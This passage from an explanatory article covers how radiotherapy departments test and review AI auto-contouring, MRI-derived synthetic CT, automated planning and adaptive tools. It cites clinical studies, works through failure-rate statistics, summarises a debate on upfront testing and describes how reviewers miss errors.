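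In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, researchers at the University of Yamanashi in Japan tested the software on 69 cases, 39 of which were atypical because of a pacemaker, a partly or wholly collapsed lung, a rectal spacer, excessive gas in the rectum or an artificial hip. Four reviewers rated every contour, and a contour failed if at least two judged that it needed complete redrawing or that the tool had not recognised the organ.

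| Organ | Failure rate, typical cases | Failure rate, atypical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Aorta | 10% | 60% |
| Oesophagus | 16% | 40% |
| Seminal vesicles | 0% | 38% |
| Heart | 0% | 27% |
| Rectum | 0% | 17% |
| Prostate | 0% | 0% |

The heart contour failed in 4 of the 35 chest patients (11%), all of them atypical, so a test on typical patients alone would have missed the problem. But because the sample included extra difficult cases, 11% isn't the failure rate a department should expect in daily work. If atypical patients made up a tenth of the workload, the expected rate would be about 3%. Staff should therefore report results for typical and atypical patients separately. They should also be cautious about results from small subgroups, such as the study's five patients with artificial hips.

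Good results from the vendor do not replace testing on local cases. *AAPM Task Group Report 332* (Smith, Blasi and colleagues, 2025) advises physicists on closed or "black box" systems, whose inner workings the user cannot inspect, including machine learning in planning software. Vendors now often supply test data and procedures with their equipment, and the report asks physicists to establish how independent the vendor's validation is, which parts of the system are unknown, and whether a vendor's tool is a service tool or a true quality assurance tool. For auto-contouring, this means finding out where the vendor's test scans came from and who drew the reference contours. If both came from the hospitals that supplied the training data, a high score is weak evidence of performance elsewhere.

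In a talk summarised in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), Gerd Heilemann of the Medical University of Vienna said that commissioning should examine how a model behaves under varying conditions as well as its overall scores. For example, a department could reconstruct the same scan with different slice thicknesses and check whether the contours change.

Each case also needs a reference contour. The college accepts a consensus of several clinicians, a statistical estimate of the consensus, or a contour from a treated patient that at least two independent clinicians have evaluated. Contours from treated patients take the least work to obtain, but they may cover only the part of an organ that mattered for the treatment. The Yamanashi researchers therefore cropped automatic contours that extended above or below the reference, but did not change contours that were too short. Cropping avoids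 penalising the tool for outlining more of the oesophagus than the clinician needed, but it also hides cases where the tool continued past the real end of the organ, so someone still has to look at the uncropped contours.

### Running the tests

The college requires a combination of shape measures, dose comparisons, timing and visual assessment. The shape measures should cover overlap, distance and volume. There are no agreed pass marks, so a department has to set its own, preferably before seeing the results. The differences between its own clinicians' contours are a sensible starting point.

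Experts disagree about how many cases need a dose comparison. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* describes a staged approach, in which staff first use common shape measures and then evaluate dose, time and observer variation on a subset of cases. The Royal College of Radiologists expects the dose comparison to need more cases than the shape measures, because the effect of a contour error depends on where the tumour lies. The college's argument is stronger for most organs, but it makes an exception for targets with a consistent position, such as the prostate.

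A hospital can include more patients by placing the automatic contours on plans it has already delivered, as the Yamanashi and MD Anderson teams did. This shows whether the contours would give incorrect doses, but not what plan the optimiser would have produced from them, because staff made the delivered plans with clinical contours. Among 34 patients treated for prostate cancer in Yamanashi, the automatic contours falsely indicated a breach of a dose limit for 5 bladders and 7 rectums, and such false alarms waste time. In one patient, the automatic contour hid a real breach, underestimating the dose to the hottest 2% of the rectum by 4.25 Gy.

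Staff at MD Anderson decided whether to approve the model for each part of the body separately. They approved the abdominal model after testing it on 20 patients. Its average Dice was at least 0.95 for the kidneys, liver and spleen, and 0.89 for the stomach. They rejected the breast model, which had an average Dice of 0.66 and an HD95 of 22 mm. These scores were probably poor because the maker's contouring guidelines and style differed from MD Anderson's. In one patient, the breast model outlined a shoulder as the breast.

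Averages also hid problems in organs that staff did approve. The mean dose to the oesophagus differed between automatic and clinical contours by an average of 12% of the prescription, but a median of only 1%. In a few patients the tool had ended the contour too early, and the difference reached 46%, or about 28 Gy for a 60 Gy prescription. In another patient, an updated version of the model drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. The authors recommend reporting such failures separately from the averages.

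Results for one product are weak evidence about another. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Organ Segmentation Across Multiple Anatomic Sites*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran eight commercial products on 160 planning CT scans from three institutions and compared the output with clinical contours of 31 organs. For most organs, accuracy varied significantly between products and between patients. They sorted the products into performance groups and calculated the average difference in Dice between groups. The largest differences in each body region were 0.41 for the part of the oesophagus in the neck, 0.17 for the prostate, 0.13 for the spinal cord and 0.10 for the trachea.

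Seven organs, including the heart and liver, had a mean Dice above 0.9. Another 15 were between 0.7 and 0.89, and the remaining nine, including the optic nerves and seminal vesicles, were below 0.7. Some of the variation may reflect different definitions, such as where the oesophagus begins, rather than mistakes, but a department would have to correct the contours either way. The best product for one hospital may therefore be a poor choice for another that treats different cancers. The Royal College of Radiologists advises testing products on local data before buying one, if possible.

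If the tool outlines targets, the team also has to reconsider the margins around them. Departments choose margins partly to allow for uncertainty in manual contours, and the uncertainty in automatic contours may differ. The same applies to the margins that planners add around some organs at risk.

### What 20 cases can show

Twenty cases are enough to measure typical performance and make common faults obvious. When MD Anderson first commissioned its head and neck model on 18 patients, the left parotid gland had an average Dice of 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With that spread, 18 patients are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.025.

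Rare failures are much harder to find. If a tool fails on a proportion p of patients, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n randomly chosen cases is

Chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True failure rate | Chance of a failure in 20 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

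The formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no case fails. For 20 cases, the limit is the failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of no failures. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives 13.9%, so at the usual 95% level of confidence, 20 cases without a failure are compatible with a tool that fails on almost one patient in seven. For larger samples, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases, or 1% for 300 cases. With only five cases, the number of patients with an artificial hip in the Yamanashi study, the limit would be 45%.

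A single failure is equally hard to interpret. One misplaced spinal canal among 18 chest patients is a rate of 5.6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 27%. More cases would narrow the interval. The failure is still useful, because staff now know this error can happen and can look for it.

These calculations apply to each organ separately. Testing ten organs in 20 patients produces 200 contours, but only 20 for each organ. If the tool failed on each organ independently in 1% of patients, the test would have an 87% chance of revealing at least one failure, but would probably miss failures on any particular organ. The calculations also assume that the cases are a random sample of future patients and that the assessors recognise every failure.

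A local test can therefore show that a tool is unsuitable, that its contours follow a different protocol, or that it usually performs well on the kinds of patient in the sample, but it can't show that serious failures are rare enough to ignore. In a department that treats 1,000 patients a year, a serious failure rate of 1% means ten failures. If reviewers missed one in ten, the department would treat an average of one patient a year on a seriously wrong contour.

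### The debate over testing before go-live

Given these limits, experts disagree about how much testing a hospital should do in advance. *Extensive upfront validation and testing are needed prior to the clinical implementation* (Roper, Lin and Rong, 2022) is a debate on the question. Justin Roper of Emory University argued for extensive testing, and Mu-Han Lin of the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center argued against it.

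Roper's department evaluated several commercial products over two years on more than 400 cases. In one patient with normal anatomy and a clear scan, the software outlined the lumbar spine as the bladder. In others, it drew the spinal cord very well except for a gap close to the tumour, with no cause visible on the scan. Roper argued that testing only a handful of cases might have missed both errors and given staff false confidence, leading them to review later contours less carefully. Thorough testing also helps a department choose suitable patients and set realistic expectations before anyone is at risk. However, evaluating one product took from 20 to over 200 hours, not counting the numerical analysis.

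Lin replied that a few cases are enough to reveal the common problems. For example, if the maker trained a model on patients without rectal spacers, testing it on patients with spacers quickly shows the errors between prostate and rectum. Rare errors are harder to find because, without details of the training data, staff don't know which patients to include. Lin asked how many cases a hospital would have to sample blindly to discover them. Many departments also lack the people and software for a large study, which needs expert reference contours and has no agreed thresholds for judging the results. Lin preferred a small representative test, followed by supervised clinical use with a careful check of every patient. A reviewer scrolling through the scan would notice a bladder contour in the spine, and simple software could detect a gap in the spinal cord contour.

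Roper saw the lack of agreed thresholds as a reason for people to examine more test cases. He accepted that even a well-resourced clinic may find it impractical to repeat a thorough test for every software update, and asked vendors to let hospitals process many cases at once. Both wanted formal guidance and considered human review of the contours essential.

The arithmetic supports Lin's doubts about sampling. Even 400 cases have only a 33% chance of revealing a failure that affects one patient in a thousand, and Roper's cases covered everything from the head to the pelvis, so far fewer of them tested the bladder. But Lin's solution requires someone to think of an error before writing software to catch it, and few people would have thought of a bladder in the spine. Large tests are most useful for discovering such errors. Once one hospital has found one, others can add a check for it without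 repeating the study.

Roper called pooling test data among clinics an immediate, practical way to make testing more efficient, especially where contouring practices agree. Fifteen hospitals that each contributed 20 cases would have 300, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that affects 1% of patients. They could also collect unusual cases that no single hospital sees often. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* argues for open, high-quality reference datasets, which would reduce the work of drawing reference contours. The Royal College of Radiologists lists testing on another centre's data as optional.

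Pooled results are meaningful only if the hospitals run the same software version and define organs in the same way. Pooling cannot replace the local test, because a failure caused by one hospital's scanner will appear only in that hospital's 20 cases. Vendors can also train their models on public datasets, and a model tends to score better on scans it was trained on, so hospitals that share data would benefit from keeping some cases private.

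### Writing the scope of use

The team uses the test results to set the scope of use. The college asks for a list of the structures, imaging protocols, clinical protocols, dose schedules and patient groups for which the department has commissioned the tool, along with any exclusions and special conditions. It advises testing the tool on cases such as artificial hips, pacemakers, previous surgery and scans with an extended field of view, and excluding them if the tool performs poorly or fails more often.

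For the lung cancer example, part of the document might look like this:

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Lungs, heart, spinal canal | Approved, with correction where needed |
| Oesophagus | Approved on condition that the reviewer checks both ends |
| Heart for stereotactic treatment | Not approved, because the local definition includes the pulmonary artery |
| Scans | Planning CT without contrast agent, on the two scanners tested |
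| Collapsed lung | Excluded after poor test results |
| Previous lung surgery | Excluded until the department has tested enough cases |

The last row concerns patients whom the test did not cover. MD Anderson took a more permissive approach. Its staff describe the intended use as routine CT scans of typical anatomy and ask for careful review when a patient has unusual anatomy, serious artefacts or changes after surgery. This keeps the tool available to more patients, but it relies on the reviewer to notice errors that nobody in the department has seen before. Excluding these patients is safer when the department could easily draw the contours by hand. If the software allows it, staff can also remove unapproved structures from the templates to prevent accidental use.

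Tests on old scans often bypass the department's normal systems. The Yamanashi researchers, for example, carried scans to a separate computer on storage devices. Heilemann therefore recommends shadow running, in which the tool processes current patients' scans without influencing their care, and then introducing the tool in phases. Shadow running can reveal practical faults, such as scans that never reach the tool or contours that arrive under the wrong name. It also adds recent local cases to the test with little extra work.

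### Training users and keeping a manual pathway

During testing, the team compiles a list of errors for the people who will review the contours. The college describes several kinds of error that differ from typical human mistakes. A tool may include a distant organ of similar brightness, leave holes or missing slices, or let the brainstem overlap the spinal cord. It may also mistake the trachea for part of another organ that contains air. New users can practise on local cases with known errors. They also need to know where the training data and definitions differ from local practice, and which patients the scope excludes.

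Reviewing a contour is a different skill from drawing one, but both require the same knowledge of anatomy. The college expects everyone who approves automatic contours to be able to draw them by hand, and suggests that experienced staff contour some cases manually to keep in practice. Trainees need this practice too. The European teams in the study by De Kerf and colleagues also feared that staff who rarely draw contours would find it harder to notice subtle errors.

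The department needs those skills because it must always be able to work without the tool. Software can fail, and a cloud service may shut down if its maker goes out of business. Some clinical trials define organs differently from the tool or don't permit automatic contours, and patients outside the scope of use need manual contours from the start. The department therefore needs enough trained staff, with enough time in their schedules, to contour these patients manually without delaying treatment.

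## Commissioning synthetic CT, automatic planning and daily adaptive tools

The commissioning steps are the same for every AI tool, but the tests differ when the output is not a contour. Staff can lay an automatic contour over a scan to find errors. But a synthetic CT replaces the scan they would check it against, a treatment plan has no single correct version, and an adaptive tool must produce usable contours and a new plan while the patient waits.

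| Tool | Tests that carry over from auto-contouring | Tests to add |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic CT | Dose comparison; local cases with unusual anatomy | Density error; accuracy of patient positioning; transfer from the MRI scanner to the planning software |
| Automatic planning | Dose goals; blinded comparison; editing time | Delivery on the treatment machine; whether organ doses could be lower; which plan clinicians choose for real patients |
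| Daily adaptive tools | Shape measures; clinician ratings; editing time | Length of the whole session; several daily images of the same patient; a fallback if the tool fails |

### How software turns MRI into density

A CT scanner measures how strongly each voxel absorbs X-rays and expresses the result in Hounsfield units (HU). Air is −1000 on this scale, water is 0 and dense bone can exceed 1000. The planning software converts these values into electron density. MRI brightness depends mainly on how much hydrogen the tissue contains and how that hydrogen responds to magnetic fields, so it has no fixed relationship to density. Bone and air are especially hard to tell apart because both are dark on most MRI scans.

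The simplest conversion method, bulk density assignment, divides the image into a few tissue types and gives each type one HU value. Atlas methods use matched MRI and CT scans from earlier patients. Most deep learning methods train a network on such pairs to match the real CT voxel by voxel. Villegas, Dal Bello and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and opportunities in the development and clinical implementation of artificial intelligence*, point out that this training optimises image similarity, although dose and patient positioning matter more in the clinic. A department therefore has to test image similarity, dose and positioning.

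### Testing density, dose and positioning

The tests need patients who have had both an MRI and a planning CT. The CT serves as the reference, but the anatomy may have changed between the scans. For training data, Villegas and colleagues say the acceptable gap can be as short as half an hour for the abdomen, a day or two for the head and neck, and longer for the brain. The same reasoning applies to test cases.

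Two averages describe the density error:

Mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/N) × Σ |sCT − CT|

Mean error (ME) = (1/N) × Σ (sCT − CT)

Here sCT and CT are the HU values of the same voxel in the synthetic and real scans, and the sum covers all N voxels inside the body. MAE is the average size of the errors. ME shows whether the synthetic CT is too dense or not dense enough overall, although positive and negative errors can cancel. If the values are 50 HU too high throughout, the dose calculation treats 10 cm of soft tissue as about 10.5 cm. A typical X-ray beam loses roughly 4% of its dose per centimetre, so the calculated dose at that depth is about 2% too low.

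MAE can hide a serious local error. If the software mistakes a 1 cm³ air cavity in the sinuses for bone, those voxels may be wrong by 1,800 HU, but in a head of 4,000 cm³ this adds less than 0.5 HU to the MAE. A beam through the cavity appears to cross the equivalent of an extra 1.5 cm of water, so the calculated dose behind it is about 6% too low. If the department planned on this image, the optimiser could compensate for the nonexistent bone by increasing the dose from that direction.

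For the dose test, staff make a plan on the real CT and recalculate it on the synthetic CT with the same beams and contours. They compare points on the dose-volume histograms, and often the whole dose distribution as well, using the gamma index. For each point in one distribution, the software looks for the closest match nearby in the other, combining distance and dose difference:

γ = smallest value of √((distance / 2 mm)² + (dose difference / 2%)²)

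A point passes if γ is 1 or less. The pass rate depends on the settings. For example, including large low-dose regions can raise the pass rate despite errors near the target. Even at a pass rate of 95%, one point in twenty fails, and the failures may all lie in one important region.

*Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest comparison of image quality and dose, using results from SynthRAD2025, a competition with scans of 2,362 patients from five European centres. Entrants converted either MRI or cone-beam CT, the lower-quality scan from the treatment machine, into synthetic CT. Image similarity scores correlated strongly with how well software could outline organs on the synthetic CT, but only moderately with dose accuracy. The remaining errors were concentrated at the edges of air and bone, and their effects extended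 along the beam path.

In the MRI task, the best gamma pass rates were above 98% for X-ray plans but only about 85% for proton plans. Protons stop at a depth that depends on the density of the tissue they pass through, so a density error can move the high-dose region. The researchers also optimised the proton plans without the usual allowance for such errors, which may have made the plans more sensitive to them. Good X-ray results therefore don't justify using the same tool for proton treatment.

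The third test covers positioning, because an MRI-only department aligns the patient to the synthetic CT at each session. Staff align the same cone-beam scan first with the real CT and then with the synthetic one. The difference between the two recommended couch shifts, in millimetres and degrees, is the error the synthetic CT would introduce. Departments that align patients using flat X-ray images need a separate test, because the skull or implanted gold markers may not show correctly in projections made from a synthetic CT.

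### The MESCAL benchmark

Until recently, each hospital had to set its own limits for these tests. MESCAL, a European-led collaboration, has produced a shared dataset and tolerances for X-ray treatment. In *Standardizing MRI-only radiotherapy commissioning* (2026), Cusumano, Maspero and colleagues collected scans from 16 patients with brain tumours and 16 with pelvic tumours at two centres. They ran four commercial products on the scans, producing three or four synthetic CTs per patient, and compared each with the planning CT.

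| Result | Pelvis | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| MAE within the body | 30–70 HU | 40–130 HU |
| Largest difference in dose-volume measures | 3% | 4% |
| Positioning within 1 mm and 1° of the result with real CT | 74% | 89% |
| Plans that met the dose criteria | 37 of 43 (86%) | 30 of 39 (77%) |

To meet the criteria, a plan needed dose-volume differences below 2% and a gamma pass rate of 95% at 2% and 2 mm. The brain had the better positioning results but the worse dose results, so both tests were needed.

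The team based its tolerances on the plans that met the criteria. According to a conference summary in ESTRO's 2026 abstract book, the mandatory range for each measure runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those plans, and the stricter optimal range from the 10th to the 90th. A physicist can run the department's software on the MESCAL scans and check whether the results fall within these ranges.

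The tolerances describe what current products achieve when their dose results are acceptable. Because of how the team defined the mandatory range, about one accepted plan in ten falls outside it on any given measure. A result slightly outside the range is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault. The team did not use positioning as a criterion for accepting plans, so a synthetic CT with accurate doses could contribute to the tolerances even if it aligned poorly. The sample is also small, with 82 plans from only 32 patients.

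Like a good result in pooled contouring tests, a good result on the MESCAL scans can't replace tests on the department's own scanner and patients. The researchers leave full validation to each site.

### Faults in the scan and the workflow

Many faults in synthetic CT arise before the software converts the MRI. In *Synthetic CT artifacts in MR‐only brain radiotherapy*, Lee, Ayan and colleagues (2026) scanned 28 patients at Ohio State University and obtained 25 synthetic CTs. Nine needed realignment, probably because the patient had moved between MRI sequences. Oil-filled markers on the immobilisation mask disturbed the synthetic CT in all ten patients who had them. In one patient, a badly placed receiver coil led the software to classify parts of the skin and skull as air, although the MRI looked acceptable.

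Other errors came from the conversion method. In 16 of the 25 cases, the software misclassified tissue where bone, air and soft tissue meet. In two of the five patients with previous surgery, it classified surgical mesh as bone and the neighbouring bone as air. The hospital used an older atlas method that combined four MRI sequences. The vendor's newer deep learning version needs only one sequence, so movement between sequences should affect it less, but poor coil placement and altered anatomy could still cause errors.

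Physicists normally test a radiotherapy workflow by sending a phantom, an object that stands in for a patient, through every step from scan to treatment. Villegas and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for MRI-only treatment, because no commercial phantom produces an MRI scan that the software can convert to a synthetic CT. They suggest a trial run with an anonymised patient's images instead. Staff check that the synthetic CT reaches the planning software with the right labels, that the body outline is intact, that the immobilisation devices are visible on at least one image, and that auto-contouring still works on the synthetic CT.

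A network may also generate plausible but false tissue, for instance around an unexpected metal implant, and without a real CT staff have nothing to check it against. Hospitals therefore often introduce the method in stages and keep CT available. *Clinical implementation of a commercial synthetic computed tomography solution for radiotherapy treatment* (Emin, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm tested a product for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, on past patients and then validated it prospectively. Under the protocol in *sCT-Feasibility*, staff compare the MRI-only and standard workflows at several points during treatment and return the patient to the standard one if the differences are too large. The researchers expect 90% of patients to complete MRI-only treatment.

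### Why a planning model repeats past habits

A planning model trained on earlier plans learns which doses planners usually accepted for similar anatomy. In many products, a network predicts the dose distribution and an optimiser then looks for beam settings that reproduce it, a step called dose mimicking. If planners at the training hospital often stopped lowering the rectal dose once it met its limit, even when they could have gone further, the model will predict the same unnecessarily high dose, and the resulting plan can still meet every goal. Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, note that no well-defined optimal plan exists and that such models may imitate human planners rather than surpass them.

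Automated planning that consistently imitates past plans can still be an improvement. Cardenas, Harms and Wang (2026) is a *Parallel/Opposed* debate on how much automated planning should rely on people. Carlos Cardenas cites a study in which plan quality varied widely between planners who had the same instructions, and argues that routine plans should need no manual adjustment. Joseph Harms wants planners to remain involved, partly because individual patients have needs that a standard model may not account for. For example, sparing the lungs may matter more than usual for a patient with interstitial lung disease.

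Harms and Cardenas both cite a breast cancer study in which AI plans met all dose goals in 74% of patients, and in 86% after small manual adjustments. Dosimetrists also adjusted 35% of the plans that had already met every goal. Harms sees this as evidence that planners notice things the goals miss, while Cardenas sees it as a source of needless variation. A blinded comparison of those plans before and after adjustment would help show who is right.

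Counting the goals each plan meets can also favour the wrong plan. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) studied 78 patients with throat cancer in Groningen. For 16 of them, staff also made a fully manual plan. The manual plans met all goals in all 16 patients, and the AI-based plans did so in 14. But the AI-based plans gave lower doses to the parotid glands (mean 15.8 Gy versus 16.9 Gy) and the spinal cord (maximum 30.3 Gy versus 33.2 Gy). In the full group, AI-based plans that missed a coverage goal missed it by at most half a percentage point. A planner had spent about two hours refining each AI-based plan, so the comparison doesn't show how good the unedited output was.

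The Groningen department also uses a separate tool to estimate how low each organ dose could be, based on how much of the organ overlaps the target. The estimate helps identify plans that meet their limits but could spare an organ further. It is useful at commissioning and afterwards, when most patients no longer have a manual plan for comparison.

When clinicians choose between an AI plan and a manual plan without knowing which is which, they judge the overall compromise between tumour and organ doses, but the result depends on who is choosing. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, oncologists considered 90–95% of the AI plans acceptable. Two of the four almost never preferred the AI plan to the manual one, while the other two often did, so a department with a single reviewer could have reached either conclusion. Several clinicians should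 judge each pair blind, and the physicist should report their choices alongside the dose results. As with any plan, staff also have to confirm by measurement that the machine can deliver the AI plan accurately.

### Choosing plans in simulation and in live care

The best-known evidence that test conditions affect these choices comes from *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021). The study compared machine and human plans for 100 patients at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. The software based each new plan on those of the most similar cases among 99 past patients. Half of the study patients had already finished treatment, so the oncologist's choice did not affect their care. The other half were about to start treatment and would receive the chosen plan.

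Oncologists chose the machine plan in 83% of simulated cases and 61% of live ones, according to the hospital network UHN's own account, *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021). They considered 89% of the machine plans acceptable overall. Van Bruggen and colleagues cite 86% for the live phase, so preference changed much more than acceptability.

Thomas Purdie, one of the researchers, suggested that physicians may judge differently when they feel a patient's care is at stake. Distrust of machines does not fully explain the drop, because the oncologists did not know the source of each plan, although they may have recognised some by their style. They may also have examined the plans more closely when their choice would affect treatment. The two phases also involved different patients, and with about 50 in each, the size of the 22-point drop is very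 uncertain (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 39 points). In the 2026 debate, Harms says that several prospective studies have found a smaller drop of a few percentage points.

The dose advantage of automatic plans can persist even if physicians' preference for them falls. In *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script*, physicians preferred the automatic plans in most comparisons during validation, and the reductions in organ dose persisted among 1,000 consecutive patients with head and neck cancer. The Toronto hospital went on to use machine plans for most of its prostate patients, although it took more than two years to get everyone comfortable with software that had taken about six months to build.

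In the newer study, Neugebauer and colleagues tested automatic contouring and planning together. For 22 consecutive patients with prostate cancer in Heidelberg, staff prepared treatment in the usual way, and software then produced its own contours and plan from the CT scan. Oncologists who had not drawn the targets compared the results blind and chose which plan to use. They judged 19 of the automatic plans and 21 of the conventional ones acceptable. They preferred the conventional plan in 11 cases and the automatic one in 4, rated 6 pairs equivalent and rejected both plans for one patient.

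The main reason was that the automatic targets were smaller, with a median volume of 54 cm³ compared with 68 cm³. All 22 automatic plans received the top rating for target coverage, compared with 19 of the conventional plans, but each plan only had to cover its own target, however small. The comparison was also uneven because clinicians could use MRI for 10 of the patients and the software could not.

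A department should first test the planning model on contours that clinicians have approved, and then test the complete chain. Otherwise it can't tell whether a poor plan is due to the contours or the planning. In three Heidelberg patients, the automatic target overlapped a neighbouring organ, which the planning model was not designed to handle, and the reviewers rejected all three plans. Preparation time fell from 87 minutes to 9, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the 87 minutes included the physician's review and target outlining, while the 9 covered only the automatic process.

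### Adapting treatment while the patient is on the couch

In online adaptive treatment, staff have limited time to approve the day's contours and plan before the beam comes on. The bladder fills and the prostate can move while they work (*Feasibility of automated AI-based contouring and stable radiomic feature assessment*), so a contour that staff spend ten minutes perfecting may no longer match the anatomy. Long sessions can also make patients uncomfortable and restless, according to *Innovative approaches in precision radiation oncology*.

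In a talk summarised by ESTRO, Sarah Osman of University College London Hospitals said that risk analyses from several institutions attribute failures in online adaptive treatment mainly to human factors, time pressure and the complexity of the process. An untimed review of contours in a quiet office can't reproduce that time pressure or complexity.

University Medical Center Utrecht developed a contouring tool for patients treated on an MR-linac, a linear accelerator with a built-in MRI scanner. *Deep learning-enhanced image registration for accelerating daily adaptive magnetic resonance imaging-guided prostate radiotherapy* (Zachiu, Bol and colleagues, 2026) reports on its use in 275 patients between November 2024 and January 2026. Each patient had five sessions of 7.25 Gy. A neural network outlines the bladder and rectum on the planning scan and the daily scan. Image registration software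 uses these outlines as guides to warp the approved planning contours, including the target, onto the day's anatomy. This preserves the oncologist's judgement about the target, whose edges are often difficult for networks to locate.

Before go-live, one oncologist graded the tool's contours on 105 pairs of images from ten patients. The target needed no correction in 70 pairs and the bladder none in 91, but two bladder contours needed several major corrections. Corrections always took less than two minutes. The test included images from different days and from the same session, which matters because a tool can work well one day and fail the next if the same patient arrives with a much fuller bladder.

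In clinical use, radiographers check and correct the target, bladder and rectum contours only within 2 cm of the clinical target volume, where errors usually matter most. A dose limit for the whole bladder would therefore be assessed partly on an uncorrected contour. A department that adopts this rule should check that its dose limits are still appropriate.

Radiographers recorded contouring times for 59 patients in the first three and a half months. The median was about 190 seconds, compared with about 470 seconds for the vendor's software the hospital had used before. The earlier figure came from a separate group of 34 patients treated between September and November 2024. Because patients were not randomised, differences between the groups may explain part of the reduction. Practice with the new tool probably doesn't explain any of it, since times stayed roughly stable after the tool was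 introduced.

The software took about 90 seconds on average, leaving roughly 100 seconds for a person. Zachiu and colleagues estimate that checking the contours can take 90 to 120 seconds even when nothing needs correction. Better contours would therefore save little more time, and pressure to go faster would mostly reduce the time spent checking.

The tool produced particularly poor contours in 19 of the 1,375 sessions (1.4%). In ten, the network failed to outline the bladder reliably, and in nine, the registration failed because organs had moved by more than 2.5 cm. Because each patient has five sessions, up to 7% of patients may have had at least one such failure. Staff caught and corrected all 19, and the researchers conclude that treatment safety was unaffected, although they could count only the failures that someone noticed.

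Phantoms are more useful here than for MRI-only planning. The test in *Development of a phantom‐based end‐to‐end QA workflow for online adaptive radiotherapy* covers a CT-based adaptive system from imaging to delivery, and one person can complete it in about the time of a normal session. The software could not automatically contour the structures inside the phantom, so contouring still needs tests on patient images. A department can combine phantom measurements, which check that the machine delivers the adapted plan correctly, with timed rehearsals on past patients' daily scans by the staff who will do the work. The rehearsals should include failures, so that the team can agree in advance when to redraw by hand, when to use the original plan and when to take the patient off the couch.

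## Checking each patient's output before approval

Commissioning can't rule out rare failures, so someone has to look for them in every patient's contours, ideally before planning starts. The Royal College of Radiologists treats this visual check as the main way to find errors that affect one patient or a few slices. But experiments with deliberate mistakes have shown that reviewers miss many errors. Departments therefore need a fixed routine for the review, and other checks to catch what it misses.

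### A structured review

The reviewer first confirms that the case is within the scope of use. In the lung cancer example, a collapsed lung or a scan with contrast agent would require manual contouring. The reviewer also needs to know the treatment technique, because it can determine the correct definition of an organ.

Next, the reviewer needs to display the scan properly. A CT scan contains more shades than the eye can distinguish, so the viewing software spreads a chosen range of Hounsfield units, called a window, from black to white. In the wrong window, an organ can look larger or smaller than it is. The college recommends preset windows, such as a lung window for the lungs. An abdominal window for the bowel shows the whole bowel wall and helps the reviewer avoid mistaking gas for fat. If the contours rely on a second scan aligned with the planning scan, the reviewer should check them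 on the planning scan in case the alignment is slightly inaccurate.

The reviewer then checks one structure at a time, starting with the targets and the organs close to them, where errors matter most. They look at every slice in the axial (across the body), sagittal (from the side) and coronal (from the front) planes. A spinal cord contour that stops four slices early is easy to miss when scrolling through axial slices, because it can look perfect on every slice where it appears, but the missing length is obvious in the sagittal plane.

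The reviewer decides whether to accept, edit or redraw each structure's contour. The college considers editing necessary only if it would affect the treatment plan, so a slightly ragged kidney contour far from the target can stay. The review normally comes before planning, so the reviewer has to anticipate where the dose will fall. If much of a contour is wrong, redrawing may be quicker than correcting it. The college also suggests that departments consider renaming contours after review, which shows that someone handled a contour but not how carefully they checked it.

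### Errors that look plausible

Automatic contours go wrong in characteristic ways. The examples below come from the college's list of common errors.

| Error | Example | What helps to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong length | Oesophagus or femoral head contour that stops early or continues too far | Checking both ends from the side and front |
| Missing slices or holes | Gap in the spinal cord contour | Sagittal view; software that searches for gaps |
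| Wrong tissue | Bowel contour that leaves out gas or the wall beside it | Correct window |
| Displacement by a tumour | Oesophagus pushed aside by a tumour in the chest | Following the organ from a normal section |
| Image artefact | Streaks from a hip replacement or dental work | Extra time on slices with metal |
| Altered anatomy | Horseshoe kidney, scoliosis, previous hysterectomy | Reading the patient's history first |
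| Small organ | Cochlea or optic nerve contour a few millimetres out | Magnifying the image |

A network tends to draw a smooth outline of roughly the expected shape, even where the patient's anatomy is different. Its mistakes can therefore be harder to spot than those of a hurried person, which often show as a jagged edge or a sudden jump between slices. Many products also tidy the result. For example, the software in the prostate study described below smooths outlines, removes stray pieces and fills in between slices. This corrects some faults but can remove irregularities that would have alerted a reviewer, so the reviewer has to compare the outline with the tissue underneath it.

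### Automation bias, anchoring and review fatigue

Reviewers can accept a wrong contour because of automation bias, anchoring or review fatigue. Automation bias comes from trust in the software. With anchoring, the reviewer moves the existing line in the right direction but not far enough, whether a person or software drew it. Review fatigue develops over months. The college describes staff becoming so familiar with a tool that they may not report an error that is gradually becoming more common.

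*Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) studied two oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience. Both outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand in 15 patients, then repeated the task at least two weeks later without knowing that the patients were the same. Two months after the manual phase, they corrected automatic contours for the same patients, also twice. A panel of three specialists agreed on the reference contours, and the comparison with these included ten more patients.

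| Average Dice for the prostate | Drawn by hand | Corrected automatic contour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two oncologists | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| First oncologist and the reference | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Second oncologist and the reference | 0.83 | 0.80 |

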